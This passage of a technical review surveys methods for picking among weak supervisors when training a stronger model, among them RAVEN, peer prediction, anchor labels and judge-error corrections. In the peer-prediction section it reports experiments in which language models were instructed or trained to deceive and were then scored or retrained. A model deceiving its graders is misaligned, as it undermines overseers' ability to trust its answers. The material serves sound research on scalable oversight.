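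The natural comparison is with uniform averaging, which weights the same supervisors equally throughout. The image tasks are identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), detecting tumours in slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and classifying satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The text tasks are rating Amazon reviews written by new reviewers and answering US medical exam questions with supervisors trained on Indian ones. For preferences, the figures are win rates, which measure how often GPT-4o preferred the trained student's reply to that of the same model before preference training. The table gives the main results for pools of three supervisors.

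| Task | Supervisor, % | Uniform averaging, % | RAVEN, % | Ceiling, % | PGR, uniform, % | PGR, RAVEN, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.83 | 49.38 | 52.79 | 94.76 | 9.73 | 16.25 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.90 | 72.18 | 73.67 | 97.93 | 17.13 | 21.46 |
| FMoW | 26.18 | 27.54 | 29.46 | 59.72 | 4.31 | 10.06 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90 | 67.11 | 67.90 | 74.49 | 62.02 | 66.33 |
| Amazon, Llama 1B to 8B | 68.17 | 68.45 | 71.14 | 72.15 | 6.95 | 74.56 |
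| Amazon, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 66.34 | 67.64 | 70.15 | 70.78 | 29.15 | 85.88 |
| Amazon, Qwen 0.5B to 14B | 66.34 | 70.52 | 71.34 | 75.66 | 44.80 | 53.60 |
| Medical, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 7B | 25.70 | 25.70 | 26.50 | 27.60 | −2.60 | 42.60 |
| Medical, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 70B | 25.70 | 26.08 | 27.73 | 36.37 | 3.60 | 19.00 |
| Helpful to harmless replies | 59.82 | 62.73 | 64.04 | 66.98 | 40.64 | 58.94 |
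| Summaries to human-like replies | 57.50 | 68.09 | 70.37 | 83.00 | 41.53 | 50.47 |
| Harmless replies, no shift | 59.82 | 61.43 | 63.60 | 66.98 | 22.49 | 52.79 |

RAVEN beats uniform averaging in every row, but PGR makes some of the gains look larger than they are. On the medical questions with the 7B student, the supervisor and the ceiling are only 1.9 points apart, so an improvement of 0.8 points raises the PGR from −2.60% to 42.60%. On the shifted image tasks, accuracy rises by 1.5 to 3.4 points, and on iWildCam the student is still 42 points below its ceiling.

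RAVEN's advantage also depends on the pool of supervisors. In further tests with three GPT-2 supervisors and a Qwen2.5-7B student, RAVEN had an average PGR of 29.82%, compared with 29.07% for uniform averaging. With the same kind of supervisors and a Llama-3.1-8B student, the figures were 20.97% and 14.00%.

An ablation, which tests the method with parts removed, suggests that the changing weights help more than the warm-up. Uniform averaging had a mean PGR of 10.39% over the three shifted image tasks. Adding only the warm-up raised it to 10.67%, adding only the changing weights raised it to 14.28%, and adding both raised it to 16.09%. The effect of the warm-up varied by task. When added to the changing weights, it raised PGR by 4.6 points on Camelyon17 but lowered it by 0.7 points on FMoW.

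### How often the top weight found the best supervisor

A higher PGR doesn't prove that RAVEN identifies good supervisors, since a student could also benefit from a mixture of mediocre ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore compared the final weights with the supervisors' accuracies, after first checking that supervisors who were more accurate on the new data trained more accurate students. They report a high correlation between supervisor and student accuracy but give no coefficient. In most cases, the largest weight went to the most accurate supervisor.

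The paper doesn't give the hit rate, except that there were no misses on FMoW. A random choice among three supervisors would be right a third of the time, so "most cases" is better than chance. But the ten runs per dataset are weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be, because they share supervisors. The first run used supervisors 1, 2 and 3, the second used 2, 3 and 4, and so on, so one easily identified supervisor could account for three hits.

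The misses also tended to come when the supervisors differed most in accuracy, which is when a good choice matters most. On iWildCam, the standard deviation of the supervisors' accuracies averaged 7.11 points in the hits and 9.82 in the misses. On Camelyon17, the figures were 3.38 and 6.91. This may be because the average of a pool with one good supervisor and two poor ones resembles the poor ones, so the student starts out closer to them.

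The researchers also used true labels to find the best supervisor in each pool and trained a student on its labels alone. A trainer without true labels can't do this, but the result shows what a perfect choice would achieve. The mean PGR was 15.00%, slightly below RAVEN's 16.09%. These means are from this comparison and the ablation; the main table of image results gives slightly different figures for RAVEN. RAVEN did a little worse than training on the best supervisor alone on iWildCam and better on the other two tasks.

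On FMoW, RAVEN always gave the best supervisor the most weight, yet its PGR was 10.06%, compared with 7.44% for the best supervisor. Finding the best supervisor can't explain that difference, so RAVEN must have gained something from the other supervisors' labels or from the warm-up. Jeon and colleagues credit the varied labels the student sees early in training, and note that RAVEN could beat uniform averaging even when it gave the wrong supervisor the most weight.

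### When the majority is wrong

Jeon and colleagues explain the cases where the student identifies the best supervisor by arguing that a student trained on the supervisors' plain average learns to imitate it. They assume that this average usually gives the same answers as the best supervisor, so the best supervisor is closest to the student and receives the most weight. The argument depends mainly on this assumption, which can fail when supervisors share errors.

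In a yes/no task with three supervisors, suppose supervisor A is right 85% of the time, while B and C always give the same answers and are right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to A's. The majority vote always matches B and C. A student that can fit the majority's answers will agree with B and C on every example and with A on only 64%, so the weights will move away from A, the best supervisor. Using agreement rates alone does no better, because the square-root formula would estimate B and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at 64%.

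The warm-up might prevent this. All three supervisors agree on 64% of the examples, and their shared answer is right on 93% of those. If the student learns the true pattern from these cleaner labels, it will side with A on most of the disputed examples, where A is right 71% of the time. RAVEN would then give A more weight. The student could thus add information that the votes don't contain, but only if what it learns from the agreed examples carries over to the disputed ones. The warm-up doesn't protect against an error that all three supervisors share, because they agree on those examples too and the student learns the error first. Li and Cai prove a related limit for their linear setting, where disagreements between supervisors do not reveal the error they have in common.

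RAVEN's main experiments test this assumption only weakly. The supervisors in each pool were the same kind of model, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture the diversity of human annotators. Supervisors this similar could easily share errors, but the experiments don't measure how often they did or whether the student learned those errors.

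The researchers also tried more varied pools of supervisors. With three different image models as supervisors, the mean PGR was 9.65% for RAVEN and 3.28% for uniform averaging. About 70% of the difference between them came from FMoW, where the figures were 14.2% and 0.8%. They were 10.5% and 5.5% on Camelyon17, and only 4.2% and 3.6% on iWildCam. With supervisors trained on different hospitals, camera locations or periods, the means were 10.49% and 5.46%. RAVEN therefore kept its advantage with somewhat varied supervisors, though the researchers don't report how often it found the best supervisor in these pools.

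For the image tasks, Jeon and colleagues set aside 10% of the new data for validation and chose their settings by the loss on it, but they don't say whether that loss used true labels or the supervisors' labels. This matters because Zhu and colleagues found that true validation labels can account for much of a method's apparent success. The settings included the length of the warm-up and the learning rate for the weights, which controls how far the weights can move from equality. If the loss used true labels, the search could have favoured settings that happened to put weight on the better supervisor, and RAVEN would not be strictly label-free. Jeon and colleagues tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but RAVEN had extra settings to tune.

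### Choosing a supervisor for each example

A supervisor that is poor overall may still be the best judge of some examples. RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, but Jeon and colleagues also tried separate weights for every example, and the mean PGR on the shifted image tasks fell from 16.09% to 11.73%. They suggest that the larger set of weights is harder to optimise. Another possible reason is that the linear formula, when applied to a single example, puts the weight on the supervisor closest to the student's current prediction, so the student mostly learns what it already predicts.

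*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) uses nearly the same rule with a pool of supervisors where it makes more sense. Each supervisor is a specialist trained on part of the task. A student may recognise that a picture shows a dog but get the breed wrong. A dog specialist will give the student's guess some probability, while a bird specialist will give it almost none, so the rule selects the dog specialist. The student then trains on the specialist's label instead of its own guess and can learn the right breed.

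A generalist supervisor first trains the student. The student's prediction for each example then determines which of two broad specialists labels it, and the student trains on those labels. In the next round, the improved student selects among narrower specialists. On ImageNet, Liu and Alahi split 1,000 classes among two, four and finally eight supervisors. When they used the true labels to select the right specialist, each doubling of the number of supervisors raised the accuracy of the combined labels by more than five points. When the student selected the specialist, the improvement was about two thirds as large.

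A majority vote would work badly here because only one of the eight specialists has learned any given class. The student can pick out a reliable minority that relying on agreement between supervisors would miss. The task is unusually favourable, though, because the specialists cover separate sets of classes and the student only has to recognise the general category. If it mistakes a dog for a fox and the two belong to different specialists, it will select a supervisor that cannot give the right answer.

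Using eight specialists and discarding doubtful labels raised PGR on ImageNet by more than 15% over a single generalist. On DomainNet, which contains sketches, paintings and other styles of image, PGR rose by 17% with definite labels and 14% with probabilities. Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition.

Jeon and colleagues later adapted the method to their own tasks. On the shifted image tasks, its mean PGR was 12.47%, against 19.27% for RAVEN with the same number of supervisors. It did slightly better than RAVEN on ordinary ImageNet, but its PGR was −69.89% with GPT-2 supervisors and a Qwen2.5-7B student. Selection by the student can therefore greatly harm performance when the student's early predictions or the division into specialists are poor.

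### Checking a supervisor against itself

A trainer can also learn something about a supervisor by asking it the same question in two ways. Suppose the trainer has many pairs of questions that must have the same answer, such as two wordings of one problem. If a supervisor contradicts itself on a pair, at least one of the two answers is wrong. If it does so on a fraction c of the pairs, it makes an average of at least c errors per pair. Each pair contains two questions, so

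error rate ≥ c/2

A supervisor that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs is therefore wrong on at least 10% of the questions. This bound holds without true labels or assumptions about other supervisors, but only if the questions in each pair are really equivalent. It applies only to the paired questions, which may be easier or harder than the rest of the task.

There is no matching upper limit on the error rate. In a yes/no task, the exact error rate is c/2 plus the fraction of pairs on which both answers are wrong, and that fraction can't be measured without labels. A supervisor with c = 0.2 could be wrong on anything from 10% to 90% of the questions. A supervisor with a firm misconception can have c = 0 and still be wrong every time. Checking consistency can therefore reveal that a supervisor is unreliable without showing that another one is better.

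Choosing the right pairs helps to some extent. A supervisor that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent across rewordings, but it contradicts itself on every pair of a statement and its negation, so these pairs would expose the constant supervisor that the low-loss rule picks.

To get an actual estimate of the error rate, the trainer would have to assume that errors on the two versions are independent. An error rate of e would then produce contradictions on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, so c = 0.18 would imply an error rate of 10% for any supervisor better than chance. But the same model gives both answers and will probably repeat many of its mistakes, in which case the true error rate would be higher than the estimate.

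Evidence on whether consistency predicts correctness is limited. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) compare several ways of grading language models' answers, including a consistency-based score. That score's correlation with correctness ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, depending on the size of the model that did the scoring. They caution that such correlations are inherently low when answers are marked only right or wrong, and the highest for any method they compared was 0.24.

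### Peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues mainly study peer prediction, a way of scoring answers by how well they help to predict other people's answers. Economists developed it to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Here the participants are language models, and a separate model, the expert, supplies the probabilities. The expert first estimates how likely participant t is to give its answer Aₜ. It then sees the answer Aₛ of participant s and estimates again. Participant s receives

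log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)

If seeing Aₛ raises the probability of the other answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1 instead, the score is about −0.69. These scores are summed over all pairs of participants and all experts. Unlike an agreement rate, the score doesn't increase when an answer matches one that the expert could have predicted anyway. It also works on long written solutions, which seldom match word for word.

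The theory concerns incentives. If all the models share the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by departing from it alone. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided that there are enough participants and experts. These guarantees don't establish which of several fixed supervisors is most accurate, which is what a trainer choosing among them needs to know.

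In experiments on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, with a 7B model as the expert, larger Llama models tended to get higher scores than smaller ones. Average scores for a subject also correlated with average accuracy, but the correlation ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In another test, the researchers trained an 8B model to deceive and then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

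In weak-to-strong training, the student is more capable than every supervisor, so it may be a poor choice of expert if larger experts score answers less accurately. In a test with participants of 0.5B to 8B parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness fell from 0.19 with a 0.5B expert to −0.04 with a 3B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert. Qiu and colleagues say small experts generally have an advantage because a capable expert can work out much of the answer itself and so relies less on the participants' answers. Asking a model to judge the answers directly showed the opposite trend, with a correlation of −0.02 for a 0.5B judge and 0.24 for a 7B judge. Direct judgement may therefore be the better method if the student is to grade the supervisors.

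Peer prediction can also fail when the majority is wrong. The researchers tested pools of four copies of one model and instructed some copies to deceive. With a 7B expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a 360M expert, the honest copies still scored higher against two deceptive copies, and results were mixed against three. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several candidates on a small set of tasks with true labels and keeping the one that works best.

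## The view that some true labels are needed

Inferring reliability from agreement works if supervisors make independent errors, and letting the student choose works if the student already leans towards the truth. A trainer with only unlabelled data can't be sure that either condition holds. The remaining option is to obtain true labels for a small number of examples, called anchor labels, and use them to choose between supervisors. Li and Cai argue for this in detail. They prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to make the choice in general, identify the missing information, and calculate how many anchor labels are needed to supply it.

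The proofs cover a simplified form of weak-to-strong training. Labels are numbers, such as prices or class probabilities, and error is the average squared difference from the true answer. The same student model is used for every supervisor, and it learns linearly, meaning that if it trains on an average of two supervisors' labels, its predictions are the same average of what it would have predicted after training on each supervisor's labels separately. Training a linear output layer on a frozen language model fits this description, but fine-tuning the whole model or choosing new training settings for each set of labels does not.

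### Which errors the student inherits

The simplest student in this setting learns the closest approximation to its labels that its features allow. Suppose it predicts house prices from floor area alone, and floor area is unrelated to street noise. If a supervisor overvalues large houses, the student can learn that mistake because the mistake depends on floor area. The student cannot reproduce a tendency to overvalue houses on noisy streets, so that mistake averages out.

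Li and Cai call this a projection student. Its supervisor's error splits into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out:

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

student's error = A + inherited error

Here A is the error the student would have even after training on true labels, because its features can't capture everything. The student therefore improves on its supervisor when the filtered error is larger than A.

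These formulas explain the earlier example, in which supervisors with an average error of 5 produced an average student error of either 3 or 6. The two supervisors have errors of 8 and 2, and A is 2. If the student filters out all of the larger error and inherits all of the smaller one, its error is 2 after training on the first supervisor and 4 after training on the second, for an average of 3. In this case the first supervisor is the better teacher, even though its error is four times as large. If the student instead inherits the larger error and filters out the smaller one, its errors are 10 and 2, for an average of 6.

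The same problem affects mixtures of supervisors. Standard methods for combining forecasts choose the weights that minimise the mixture's total error, but the best weights for the student minimise only the inherited part. Suppose supervisor 1 has an inherited error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 100, supervisor 2 has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.01, and their errors are uncorrelated. Minimising total error gives supervisor 2 about 99% of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.98. The best weights for the student give supervisor 1 about 99%, and the student inherits an error of only 0.0099. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two inherited errors, about 99 in this example, has no upper limit.

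Even if a trainer knew the size of every supervisor's error and how the errors correlate, they still wouldn't know how much of that error the student inherits. If the task has enough dimensions, the student's error could be anywhere from A to A plus the mixture's total error.

### The term that unlabelled data can't supply

To choose between two supervisors, the trainer needs the difference between the errors of the students they produce. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two students' predictions, f for the true answer, and E for an average over examples. Expanding the square gives

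error of s₁ = E[s₁²] − 2E[f s₁] + E[f²]

The formula for s₂ has the same last term, so it cancels when we subtract:

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = E[s₁²] − E[s₂²] − 2E[f (s₁ − s₂)]

The trainer can compute E[s₁²] and E[s₂²] by running both students on unlabelled examples. The last term contains the true answer, which unlabelled data does not include.

This derivation works for any two trained students, including fine-tuned language models, as long as they are compared by squared error. Li and Cai need the student to be linear to extend it to mixtures. Knowing one missing number for each supervisor after the first is then enough to compare every possible mixture.

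Deciding whether to train on supervisor g's labels at all requires a different number, E[f (g − s)], where s is the resulting student. For a projection student, g − s is the part of the labels that the student can't represent, while s₁ − s₂, which matters for choosing between supervisors, lies entirely within what it can represent. The two decisions therefore depend on separate parts of the truth. If the trainer knows that the student can represent the true answers exactly, the gain from training equals the misfit, measured as a squared difference. The trainer can then calculate the gain without true labels, but still can't tell which supervisor is best.

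### Two worlds with the same data

Li and Cai use a small example to prove that the missing term can change the decision. Each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independent coin flips coded +1 and −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 labels each example 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. A student trained by supervisor 1 therefore learns 2u + z, and one trained by supervisor 2 learns −2u + z.

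The true answer is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. Nothing that the trainer can observe differs between the worlds, but the errors do:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training | −1 | 3 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from training | 3 | −1 |
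| Best weights | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

For instance, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z in world A, so its squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Its student gets the same part wrong and also misses v, which adds 1. The two students' average squared predictions are both 5 and cancel, so which student is better depends only on the missing term. The difference between their errors is −4 in world A and +4 in world B.

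A label-free procedure must behave the same way in both worlds, no matter how many students it trains or how it compares them. If it chooses the best weights for world A, the student's error is 2 in that world and 3 in the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both, and no label-free procedure can guarantee a lower expected error. One noise-free true label would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

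In this example, one supervisor's labels run opposite to the truth in each world, so a trainer who could assume that every supervisor is somewhat informative would rule out both worlds. Li and Cai's second example avoids this problem. The true answer is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. Supervisor 1 can use only u, supervisor 2 can use only v, and each has learned the best possible fit to the truth, so their labels are u and v. Both have an error of exactly 5 in both worlds. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. Its error is 4.83 after training on one supervisor and 7.5 after training on the other, and the sign of 2z determines which supervisor gives the lower error. So even a trainer who knew exactly how reliable each supervisor was couldn't tell which one to use.

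These proofs show that no label-free method can always work, though one might still usually work on real pools. RAVEN gave its largest weight to the most accurate supervisor in most of its image experiments, but this success depended on facts about those supervisors that a trainer can't confirm on a new task without true labels.

### Assumptions that narrow the gap

Knowing how the supervisors learned can narrow the gap. If a supervisor fits the truth as well as its features allow, its labels determine the part of the truth that those features capture. The part that no supervisor's features capture remains unknown. In the second example, the labels determine u + v but not the z part.

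The hidden part matters only if the students' predictions involve it. The supervisors' labels contain no trace of z, but the student's only feature mixes z with u and v. Training on u therefore produces the prediction (u − v + 2z)/6, which contains z/3. Training on v produces the same prediction with the opposite sign, and so contains −z/3. Li and Cai call this leakage and prove two rules about it, provided that nothing else limits the hidden part:

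- The trainer can work out the gain from every supervisor only if no student has any leakage.
- The trainer can work out the best weights only if all the students have the same leakage, because equal leakage cancels when we compare them.

The students in the second example have different leakages, so the best weights remain unknown. In another example, both students contain z/2. Supervisor 1 is then the best choice whatever the hidden part is, but training on its labels could still make the students better or worse. So a trainer can know which supervisor is best and still not know whether to train on weak labels.

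These rules require an exact formula for how each supervisor's labels depend on the truth. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, even when its architecture is known. Li and Cai describe exact formulas as an idealisation and treat language-model supervisors as the case where none is available.

A label model can also narrow the gap. Dawid and Skene's model relies on conditional independence, but Li and Cai show that choosing a supervisor for a student requires a different condition. They write each supervisor's labels as a multiple of the truth plus an error, and require that this error be uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the other supervisors' labels. This condition can fail even when the supervisors' errors are unrelated, because filtering can create a correlation.

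If the condition holds for at least three supervisors, and each student's predictions correlate at least slightly with the truth, unlabelled data determine everything needed for selection except the overall scale. Doubling every true value and halving every supervisor's multiple would leave the supervisors' labels unchanged. The square-root formula for yes/no tasks doesn't have this problem, because true labels coded +1 and −1 have a known scale and only their sign is in doubt. The trainer can estimate the scale from a few anchor labels, and the number required doesn't grow with the pool. The trainer still can't work out the gains this way, and can't check the condition without true labels.

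A trainer with a rough idea of the truth may not need anchor labels to decide whether to train. Li and Cai calculate the range of gains consistent with a starting guess and a limit on how wrong it could be. If the whole range is above zero, training helps. In the two-world example, a guess of z with suitable limits gives a range from −1 to 3 for supervisor 1, so the trainer would still need a true label.

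### The cost of anchor labels

Anchor labels supply the missing term directly. The trainer multiplies each true label by the difference between two students' predictions and averages the results. The estimate is noisy, so the chosen weights will be slightly wrong. Li and Cai measure the cost as regret, the amount by which the student's error exceeds what the best weights would have given. On average it is at most

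v² × d / n

where n is the number of anchor labels and v² is the noise variance, including any part of the truth that the trainer's starting guess doesn't explain. The unresolved dimension, d, measures how much of the difference between the students depends on the hidden part of the truth. Without known training rules, it is at most the number of supervisors minus one.

Suppose a trainer has five supervisors for a task with true labels coded +1 and −1, and has no starting guess. Then v² is 1 and d is at most 4, so 100 anchor labels keep the expected regret below 0.04 and 400 keep it below 0.01. For comparison, always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features in the student, because the trainer is only choosing among a few finished students. Li and Cai also prove that no method can improve on the form of this bound in the worst case, though the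 constant in their lower bound is only 3/256.

The number of labels needed to decide whether training helps depends on the size of the gain or loss, and an effect half as large requires four times as many labels. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of misjudging any supervisor in the pool, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 supervisors when the question was the same for all of them. When the question was independent for each supervisor, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

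Anchor labels can fail in two ways that don't show up in these averages. First, a random sample may miss a rare type of example. If a type makes up 1% of the examples, 100 random anchors have a 37% chance of including none of that type. Li and Cai show that, for this reason, two pools with the same average statistics can need very different numbers of labels. Second, the anchor labels may be systematically wrong. Extra noise only means that the trainer needs more labels, but if the labelers share a misconception, the trainer will choose the supervisor that best fits it. This is a serious concern if the aim is to supervise AI systems whose work people can't judge well.

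### Whether to use the supervisors at all

A trainer who has true labels could train the student on those alone. Choosing among a few supervisors takes few labels, but it limits the student to mixtures of what those supervisors taught. Training directly on true labels avoids that limit, but the student must then learn the whole task from a small sample.

Li and Cai give formulas for the expected error of using true labels to choose among weak supervisors and of fitting ordinary least squares to the true labels alone. The formulas assume idealised random data. One of their simulated designs has nine supervisors, a student with 50 features, a noise variance of 1, and a best mixture with an error of 0.1. With 100 true labels, the expected error is about 0.20 for choosing among the supervisors and 1.02 for least squares. With 1,000 labels, it is 0.11 for choosing and 0.05 for least squares. The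 two errors are equal at about 470 labels.

Least squares is a weak baseline, though. Li and Cai also tried ridge regression, which shrinks the student's coefficients to avoid fitting noise. When the truth depended mostly on a few features, well-tuned ridge regression on the true labels outperformed the supervisors after a few dozen labels. If the trainer knew the supervisors' training rules, ridge regression needed a few hundred. Weak supervisors are therefore most useful when true labels are very scarce, the task is too complex to learn directly from those few labels, and some mixture of supervisors comes close to the truth.

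### What the simulations establish

The simulations agree closely with the theory of how many anchor labels are needed. With 2, 4 and 8 unresolved dimensions, regret multiplied by the number of labels and divided by the noise variance was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 in the simulations. Exact calculations gave 2.16, 4.31 and 8.63.

The comparison between accuracy and teaching value depends on how Li and Cai built the data. They generated 2,000 pools of ten supervisors for each of two conditions, unstructured and structured errors, with a student that could represent 15 of 60 possible directions of error. Unstructured errors pointed in random directions, so the student inherited roughly a quarter of each supervisor's error. With structured errors, the inherited share varied widely and was often close to none or all of the error, which is why the rank correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

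None of these simulations involves a language model. The results for mixtures apply to fine-tuning only where a linear approximation of fine-tuning is accurate, and the anchor costs in particular may differ for real models.

### Ranking two supervisors with a few labels

For yes/no tasks, a trainer can work out how many true labels are needed with simple statistics. Suppose two supervisors disagree on 20% of examples, and one is 5 percentage points more accurate than the other. Exactly one of them is right on each disagreement, so the better supervisor must be the only one right on 12.5% of all examples, and the worse one on 7.5%.

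If the trainer labels random examples, they need about 300 labels to shrink the 95% margin of error to 5 points, the expected gap between the supervisors. But the supervisors agree on about 240 of those examples, where they are either both right or both wrong, so these labels don't help show which is better. If the trainer labels only examples where the supervisors disagree, the better supervisor will be right on 62.5% of them, and about 60 labels are enough to distinguish that from 50% by the same standard.

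With d for the share of disagreements and g for the accuracy gap, both as fractions, the formulas are

random examples: n = 3.84 × (d/g² − 1)

disagreements only: n = 3.84 × (d²/g² − 1)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% margin. Small gaps are expensive. If the supervisors differ by only 2 points, the trainer needs about 1,900 random labels or 380 disagreements. These are also minimum figures, because a gap equal to the margin of error gives only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, the trainer needs roughly twice as many, or about 620 random labels and 120 disagreements in the original example.

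Ranking supervisors by labelling examples where they disagree doesn't require their errors to be independent, because a mistake they share doesn't change the ranking. But these labels show only which supervisor is better, so the trainer could pick the better one without noticing that both are bad. Labelling a few examples where they agree would guard against that.

The calculation measures a supervisor's reliability but not its teaching value. To compare teaching value, the trainer can train a student on each supervisor's labels and then label new examples on which the students disagree. With answers coded +1 and −1, s₁ − s₂ is zero wherever the students agree, so only the disagreements contribute to the missing term. If the students disagree on 10% of examples and differ by 3 points in accuracy, the trainer needs to label about 40 disagreements, compared with about 420 randomly chosen examples.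 The method also requires training a separate student for each candidate supervisor.

### Correcting many noisy judgements with a few true labels

Another approach is to have a language model grade many answers and use a small set of true labels to correct its grades. Researchers developed these methods to evaluate models, but a trainer could also use them to grade supervisors' labels or students' predictions.

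Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of a supervisor's labels are correct, the judge will accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them, so the raw score is 10 points too high. The correction reverses this calculation:

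accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The trainer estimates both from examples that have true labels and the judge's judgements. In the example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5, the supervisor's actual accuracy. Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and a rule for choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to include in the labelled set.

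Whether this saves true labels depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose the supervisor's true accuracy is 50%, the trainer wants a margin of error of 5 points, and the number of judged examples is unlimited. According to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, using the judge above would take about 640 true labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. Checking the supervisor directly would take about 380. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, about 90 would be enough. Lee and colleagues also find that their method beats human labels alone only for some combinations of true accuracy and judge quality.

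*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the evaluated model's failure rate together. It chooses the values that make both the small labelled set and the large judged set most probable, but restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range. If the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, for example, the estimate of its detection rate must lie between roughly 67% and 87%. The range narrows as the trainer adds true labels. The restriction introduces some bias when the real rate lies outside the range, but it prevents a small labelled set from producing extreme estimates.

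Shen and colleagues report that this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all examples alike. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for different levels of its confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The improvements were largest when true labels were scarcest. If error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels, which helps but doesn't remove the need for them.

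A judge used to compare supervisors will accept one supervisor's mistakes more often than another's if it shares the first supervisor's misconceptions, so its specificity will differ between them. A correction based on a single pair of error rates would favour the supervisor that resembles the judge. To avoid this, the trainer would have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each supervisor, which multiplies the number of true labels needed by the number of supervisors.

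## Whether supervisors' errors are independent enough

A trainer who can't get even a few dozen true labels has to make assumptions about supervisors' errors. Methods based on agreement assume that these errors are independent given the true label, which is probably never exactly true of real supervisors. They may have been trained on the same web pages, or the same examples may be hard for all of them. The practical question is how much error supervisors can share before these methods select the wrong one, and whether language models share more than that.

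### How shared errors reverse a ranking

The three supervisors have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on a yes/no task. If their errors are independent, supervisors 2 and 3 are both wrong on 6% of the examples and agree on 62%. If supervisors 2 and 3 instead learned from the same flawed data, they might both be wrong on 15%. Their accuracies would stay the same, but they would agree on 80% of the examples. This example assumes that supervisor 1's errors are still unrelated to theirs.

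This raises m₂₃ from 0.24 to 0.60 and leaves m₁₂ at 0.48 and m₁₃ at 0.32. The square-root formula then gives

a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60) ≈ 0.51

a₂ = √(0.48 × 0.60 / 0.32) ≈ 0.95

a₃ = √(0.32 × 0.60 / 0.48) ≈ 0.63

These values correspond to estimated accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82%, so the best supervisor gets the lowest estimate. Weighting a vote by the log-odds of these estimates gives weights of 1.11, 3.64 and 1.49. Supervisor 2 then outvotes the other two together, and the combined labels are right on only 80% of the examples, compared with 83% for an unweighted majority vote and 90% for supervisor 1 alone.

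With three supervisors, the formula always gives the lowest rank to the one that isn't in the pair that agrees most often. Supervisor 1 loses first place once supervisors 2 and 3 agree on more than 66% of the examples, and it falls to last place above 74%. Agreement reaches 66% if supervisors 2 and 3 are wrong together on just 8% of the examples instead of 6%. If we code each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the correlation between their errors is about 0.11 at 66% agreement, 0.33 at 74% and 0.49 at 80%.

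The reversal happens because some pairs of supervisors share more errors than others. If every pair's errors had a correlation of 0.39, the formula would return 91.2%, 90.5% and 82.5%. All three estimates would be too high, but they would be in the right order.

### When the whole pool follows the same wrong rule

Suppose three supervisors are meant to mark solutions as correct or incorrect, but all have learned to accept long solutions and reject short ones. They follow this rule on 90%, 80% and 70% of the examples, respectively, and depart from it at random on the rest. They agree exactly as often as independent supervisors with those accuracies would, so a label model estimates their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%. If the length rule is right 60% of the time, their true accuracies are 58%, 56% and 54%.

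In this case the label model has measured how closely each supervisor follows the rule. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) explains why the votes can't reveal the error. It considers a model in which all the classifiers' votes depend on one hidden variable. If that variable is the true label, the model is the same as Dawid and Skene's, but the votes don't show whether it is.

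The ranking is still correct here because the rule is right more often than chance. If length gave the right answer only 40% of the time, the supervisors would be right on 42%, 44% and 46% of the examples, and the label model would rank them in reverse order.

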